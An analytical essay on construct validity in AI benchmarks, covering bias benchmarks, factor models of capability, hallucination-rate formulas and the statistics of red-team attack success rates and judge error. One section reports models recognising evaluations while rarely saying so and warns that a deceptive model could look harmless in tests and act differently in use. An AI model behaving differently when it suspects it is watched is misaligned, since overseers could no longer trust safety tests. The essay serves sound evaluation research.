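BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks questions about ambiguous situations. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is the most damaging result for current practice because, according to Desai and colleagues,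 that score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

The evidence on BBQ is strong because the statistics and a reading of the items support the same conclusion. The broader results are less conclusive. Desai and colleagues chose the concept labels themselves, from papers that often describe their concepts vaguely, so two "bias" benchmarks may disagree because each validly measures something different. Some concepts are also composites whose parts need not correlate. The Apgar score, for example, adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, and nobody considers it invalid just because those signs don't correlate. Desai and colleagues also did not adjust for a general ability that might raise scores on every capability benchmark. The patterns did hold, though, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

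### What validity requires

That general ability is central to a dispute about how to establish validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, responds to the call from Wallach and colleagues by arguing that convergent and discriminant validity are best established with a formal statistical model. The model must separate what a system can do from the scores it gets.

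Psychologists commonly use a factor model, B = LF + E. Here B is the table of benchmark scores, F holds each system's underlying capabilities, L records how heavily each benchmark draws on each capability, and E is error specific to a benchmark. Kearns suspected that, for language models, the largest "capability" in F would be a stand-in for size. His structured capabilities model therefore makes each capability depend on the logarithm of a system's parameter count, n:

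capability = w · log(n) + residual.

It also transforms the scores, so that they rise along an S-shaped curve from the level of guessing towards 100 percent.

Kearns fitted the factor models to results for 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. In the ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. In the structured model, three sizeable factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by scale. His own comparison casts doubt on this explanation, because a model with the S-shaped curve but without parameter counts gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent). Most of the difference between the ordinary and structured results therefore seems to come from the curve.

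Kearns also tested prediction by taking each subtask in turn, fitting to the lower 80 percent of its scores and predicting the rest. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that extracts capabilities without allowing for measurement error. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it comes from a single subtask. So he shows that a statistical model can make a validity claim testable, but not that his model finds the real capabilities.

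No such model can show from correlations among scores whether a general ability exists. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* explains that two related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability together with two specific ones.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) would start with theory. A nomological network is a web of expected relations between a concept, its measurements and other concepts. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a concept gets its meaning from its place in such a web. On this account, researchers should first write down what reasoning consists of and how it relates to other capabilities. For example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. They then build a benchmark for each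 component task, check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts, and revise the benchmarks or the theory if they don't.

This would fill a gap in the 56-benchmark study. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge correlate but had no theory of how strongly they should. Different mental abilities also correlate in humans.

Choosing the network is difficult. Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities, partly because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Kearns considers it misguided to apply such a theory wholesale to language models, and reports that earlier researchers could not get an acceptable fit when they tried to sort language-model scores by its categories. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need revision for language models, and that when theory and scores conflict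 there is no simple way to tell which is wrong, though he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

Two other accounts define validity differently. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) explains that the psychologist Samuel Messick saw validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test's scores, rather than as a property of the test itself. Michael Kane developed this view into a chain of inferences from performance to conclusion, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, if a scoring rule checks only whether an agent's script runs, the score is not evidence about the state in which the script leaves the system. Under Denny Borsboom's stricter causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

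An example in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter shows how the accounts of validity differ. A coding benchmark is highly reliable, ranking models almost identically each time, but its problems come from a tutorial website, and the models that score highest are those trained on that site. On Borsboom's account, the benchmark is invalid because memorization, rather than coding ability, causes the differences in scores. Messick would accept the scores as evidence of recall of tutorial solutions, but not of coding ability. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would look for the fault in how the benchmark's scores relate to other measures, such as a weak correlation with scores on debugging tasks.

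Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models because researchers have so far traced only narrow behaviors, such as addition, to mechanisms inside the models. He thinks Messick and Kane explain too little about what a concept means. The Stanford chapter combines the two accounts by defining validity with Borsboom's condition and treating Messick's accumulation of evidence as the way to establish it.

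Wallach and colleagues' view of validity is closest to Messick's. They treat each kind of validity as a source of evidence, judge validity relative to a purpose, and consider consequences, which they credit to him. They do not adopt Borsboom's condition, because they allow a concept either to cause observable phenomena or to be defined by them. The second option suits demeaning text, since the patterns in a text are what make it demeaning. The choice matters more for reasoning, which people usually think of as something that produces correct answers, and the framework leaves that choice to the evaluator.

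Including consequences in validity is the most disputed part of this framework. A filter that uses an accurate count to silence the people it was meant to protect is harmful, but that doesn't make the count less accurate. Critics of Messick, including Borsboom, object that such a broad notion of validity makes it hard to say where validity is established. Wallach and colleagues could answer that evaluators who ignore consequences will miss harms caused by their own definitions, such as neglect of the groups they left out. That is a good reason to examine consequences, but not necessarily to treat them as part of validity.

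Wallach and colleagues' list also gives no rule for weighing conflicting evidence. Zhu (2026) reports such a conflict in *One Capability or Many?*. He analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use. A structural test showed no separate factor for the economic benchmarks. In a predictive test, he withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, summarized either as one general index or as three factors. The three factors predicted the economic scores better than the general index did, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores scaled to a variance of 1.

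These results conflict less than Zhu suggests when he calls them opposite verdicts on the same benchmarks. The three factors also improved prediction for the other eight benchmarks, and their advantage reversed when he used tree-based prediction methods instead of linear ones. The predictive result suggests that one index misses something in the whole set, but it doesn't show that the economic benchmarks measure anything distinct. A sharper test would withhold all four economic benchmarks at once, which Zhu did not do. An evaluator who ran only one of his two tests could reach either conclusion, depending on the test, and cite a recognized kind of validity evidence for it.

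## What follows for claims about capability and risk

Developers, buyers and regulators use evaluation scores to judge what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. A vague definition of the concept being measured is most damaging when people use scores this way.

### Mathematical reasoning and open problems

The MATH and FrontierMath benchmarks rest on different ideas of mathematical reasoning, so a new system could improve greatly on one and hardly at all on the other. Both scores could be accurate, but only one would support a headline saying that the system had become better at "mathematical reasoning". Wallach and colleagues note that benchmark designers often define the concept and choose where to get the problems in a single step. Mathematical reasoning then means whatever those problems require, and readers can't easily see which abilities the designers left out.

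A weak benchmark can overstate ability, for instance when a model has already seen the answers. People usually worry about this error, but a weak benchmark can also understate ability. Suppose two systems score 98 and 99 percent on a set of competition problems. Perhaps only one could settle an open research question, but the problems are too easy to show the difference.

AI systems have since settled such questions. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The proof is direct evidence of a contribution to research, which doesn't have to be inferred from a score. But it doesn't show how often the model would succeed. To estimate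 that, we would need to know how many open problems the model had attempted and how its developers chose them.

### The denominator of a hallucination rate

A precise definition can still mislead people who read only the name of the measure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe this as the proportion of incorrect guesses when a model does not know the answer. The formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

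hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it shrinks as the model learns more facts. The table gives an example with two invented models, each of which answers 1,000 questions and gives no partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 180 |
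| Not attempted | 80 | 420 |
| Hallucination rate | 120/200 = 60% | 180/600 = 30% |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of model B but gives a third fewer false answers. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely is its hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy), so readers need the accuracy as well as the rate to calculate it. A developer who wants models to admit ignorance has good reason to use the published rate, but someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers needs the last row of the table.

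The leading models do not show this reversal. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. Net scores run from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many right answers as wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which on the same assumption means about 59 percent right and under 5 percent wrong. Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but far fewer wrong ones. Readers can make this comparison because the firm publishes accuracy and net score alongside the hallucination rate.

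Artificial Analysis also uses the word "hallucination" in its version of a legal benchmark, where it checks models' documents against the source documents. A model could easily do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Even scores with the same name can measure different things. When the firm moved to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. The firm warns that the scores fell because the questions changed, not because the models got worse.

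### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers who try to provoke undesirable behavior often report an attack success rate. This is usually the share of harmful goals they achieved, rather than the share of attempts that worked. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether a response counts as a success.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Wallach and four colleagues at Microsoft explain when two attack success rates can show that one system is safer than another, or that one method of attack works better. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They give the example of a medical trial, where comparing the two-year survival rate of patients on a new treatment with the three-year survival rate of other patients would not show that the new treatment is better, however many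 people took part.

Yet researchers have made comparisons of this kind between methods of attack. One team reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for an established one. With its own method, the team collected 392 responses for each goal and counted the goal as achieved if the most promising response satisfied the judge. With the established method, it collected one response. If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

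1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

A method that fails 99 times in 100 would therefore get a success rate of 98 percent.

The success rate for a single try and the rate for at least one success in 49 tries can't be converted into each other without more information. Suppose a system always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80. Its success rate is 20 percent whether it gets one try or 49. Another system has a 20 percent chance of complying with each of the 100 requests on each try. Its single-try rate is also 20 percent, but over 49 tries it will almost certainly comply with every request at least once. The group found a milder version of this effect in its own experiments, where the single-try rate stayed at around 20 percent in most configurations while the rate for any success in 49 tries varied widely.

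A company worried about a determined attacker should look at the success rate over many tries, while one worried about casual misuse should look at the rate over the first few. The researchers want evaluators to decide which rate matters in advance by writing a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers are likely to have, and the conditions they work under.

The models in these studies, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, so their success rates are no guide to current systems, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

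### Judge error and harmless prompts

Even when two rates estimate the same quantity, a judge's errors may differ between systems. Let α be the true probability that a response is a success under the written criteria. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successes it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it labels as successes.

Assume one try per goal. The judge will count a response as a success if the response really is one and the judge recognizes it, which has probability TPR·α. It will also do so if the response is a failure and the judge gets it wrong, which has probability FPR·(1 − α). Adding these gives the expected attack success rate:

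E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* includes an example in which a judge is 80 percent accurate on each of two equally safe systems. The error rates in the table follow from the paper's figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

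System B looks much less safe, but only because the judge is readier to call its responses harmful. Testing more prompts would not help, since the error is systematic and a larger sample would only make people more confident in the wrong answer. If evaluators know the judge's error rates for each system, they can correct the result by solving the equation for α:

α = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

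This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of each system's responses, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that researchers rarely report these rates for each system. The rates can differ between systems. One team noticed that its judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models.

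False positives matter more as systems get safer. Suppose a system misbehaves in response to 1 percent of prompts, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. On average, the judge will flag almost 6 percent of responses (0.009 + 0.0495), and about 85 percent of those will be false alarms.

The prompts can also be at fault. In a large comparison of attack methods, researchers wrote 160 prompts meant to be harmful, ten for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. Even without any attack, the models were counted as failing on 31 to 52 percent of them. The Microsoft group read the prompts and found that many asked for things no policy forbids, such as an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Of the ten prompts on political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade, seven were borderline and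 two were clearly acceptable. The original researchers had presented a success rate of over 80 percent in this category as a failure to enforce an explicit ban, but much of that figure may reflect models answering reasonable questions.

Writing down the success criteria makes such faults easier to find, but the criteria also have to be sensible. The Microsoft group imagines defining undesirable behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply this definition almost perfectly, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. The usual definition, that a system is safe if it refuses harmful requests, is far better, but other researchers increasingly question it.

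### When a model suspects a test

Testers can observe only how a system behaves when they test it. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, warns that a deceptive model that recognizes an evaluation may try to appear harmless, then behave differently in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

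If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its behavior in the test may not represent its behavior in deployment, although recognition alone does not prove that the behavior changes. This problem is harder to fix than an unrepresentative set of prompts. Evaluators can reweight prompts to match typical use, but reweighting does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested.

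### Evaluations that "kind of work"

Wallach and colleagues have heard people say that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work", and that everyone uses them anyway. They reply that this is no longer good enough now that people use AI systems in so many settings. They add that researchers already want more standardized evaluation, and they offer their framework as one way to achieve it.

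This shows demand for something better, but it doesn't identify a wrong decision that a flawed evaluation would cause. In the judge example, by contrast, a buyer who compared rates of 0.46 and 0.60 would reject one system as less safe when the two are equally safe.

The objection still has some force. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism of attack success rates but denies that it makes safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, with no harmful outputs, should change our minds. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a system produces harmful outputs on 0.5 percent of prompts as it is if the rate is 1 percent, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. A system that produces harmful outputs once in 1,000 prompts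 would have a clean result on the same 520 prompts about 59 percent of the time.

Using more prompts helps only up to a point. Kaur calculates that finding no harmful outputs in 100,000 prompts would less than double the odds that a system has the lower of two such rates if the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Developers therefore need other kinds of evidence for the rarest and most serious harms. Kaur assumes that the trials are roughly independent, which may not be true if a model recognizes tests. The results still support a limited version of the objection, that existing benchmarks can work for common harms if the prompts and the judge are sound.

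Testers also don't always need a rate, because a single example of a serious failure can show developers what to fix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* explicitly exempts this kind of testing from its criticism.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to use the language of measurement. Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy on math problems. They also ask how evaluators could "systematize" AI-driven productivity. Wallach's group uses the same word, but Keller and colleagues do not cite the group, so the shared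 word is not evidence of influence.

In January 2026 NIST released a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft tells evaluators to specify the capability they want to assess and to document whether a benchmark measures it directly or only serves as a stand-in. It also advises them not to generalize results beyond their intended scope. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that another NIST draft sets out a four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments around "measurement concepts of interest".

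The clearest link to Wallach and colleagues is in *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, and it recommends that they first decide why they are evaluating, then define what they want to measure, and then consider whether the test measures it. It cites both the position paper and the shared standard that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in 2024. However, it does not adopt the four levels, and the citations alone don't show how much this work influenced the guidance.

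Some of that advice addresses the problems with attack success rates. The Network tells evaluators that the number of attempts affects a result, that how they combine attempts changes what they measure, and that they should check automated judges against human judgments. But it is wrong to say that using the same graders and scoring criteria "ensures" that evaluators are comparing the outputs rather than differences in how they are judged. The example with rates of 0.46 and 0.60 is a counterexample, because the judge and the criteria are the same for both systems.

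The Network's guidance is also narrow, leaving out adversarial testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. Many of the hardest disputes about definitions arise in those areas. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader in one respect because, as the Network notes, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to the real world.

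### Better measurement and the power to decide

Wallach and colleagues do not promise that better measurements will improve how people develop, use or regulate AI. They say their framework is "not a panacea" and will often reveal that an evaluation falls short of its designers' hopes. Social scientists have repeatedly found that understanding a problem better does not automatically lead to better policy. To change policy, researchers would also have to make a sustained effort to bring their findings to policymakers.

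In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) use Wallach and colleagues' framework to explain why many benchmarks lack validity, but argue that more reliable benchmarks would not be enough, because they see power as the obstacle. Well-funded companies and elite institutions create most of the popular benchmarks, and high scores bring them prestige, customers and influence over what other researchers work on. Smaller laboratories have to compete on those terms or risk having their work ignored. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described injustices that can arise from ordinary behavior without anyone intending them. They consider this injustice avoidable because the most powerful companies could change the system but have not.

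Wallach and colleagues also want more people to take part, but inviting people to comment on a definition does not give them authority over it. In the workshops on AI-generated images, for example, the researchers decided what to do when participants disagreed. Branford and Kraft would go further by having communities lead evaluations and letting people contest decisions about AI systems in public forums. They accept that science needs some shared standards, but say little about how a regulator could compare systems if each community applied its own.

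Wallach and colleagues also overstate parts of their case. They call many benchmarks "largely useless", partly based on a review by Bean and colleagues that covered only what the benchmarks' designers reported. They urge scepticism about claims of near-human reasoning because the companies making those claims profit from them. The profit motive is a reason to check these claims, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture is correct regardless of who profits from it.

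Their strongest example is FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI, which built it, agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released o3. OpenAI promoted that model partly on its FrontierMath results. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. A careful definition of mathematical reasoning would not have revealed any of this to people reading the scores.
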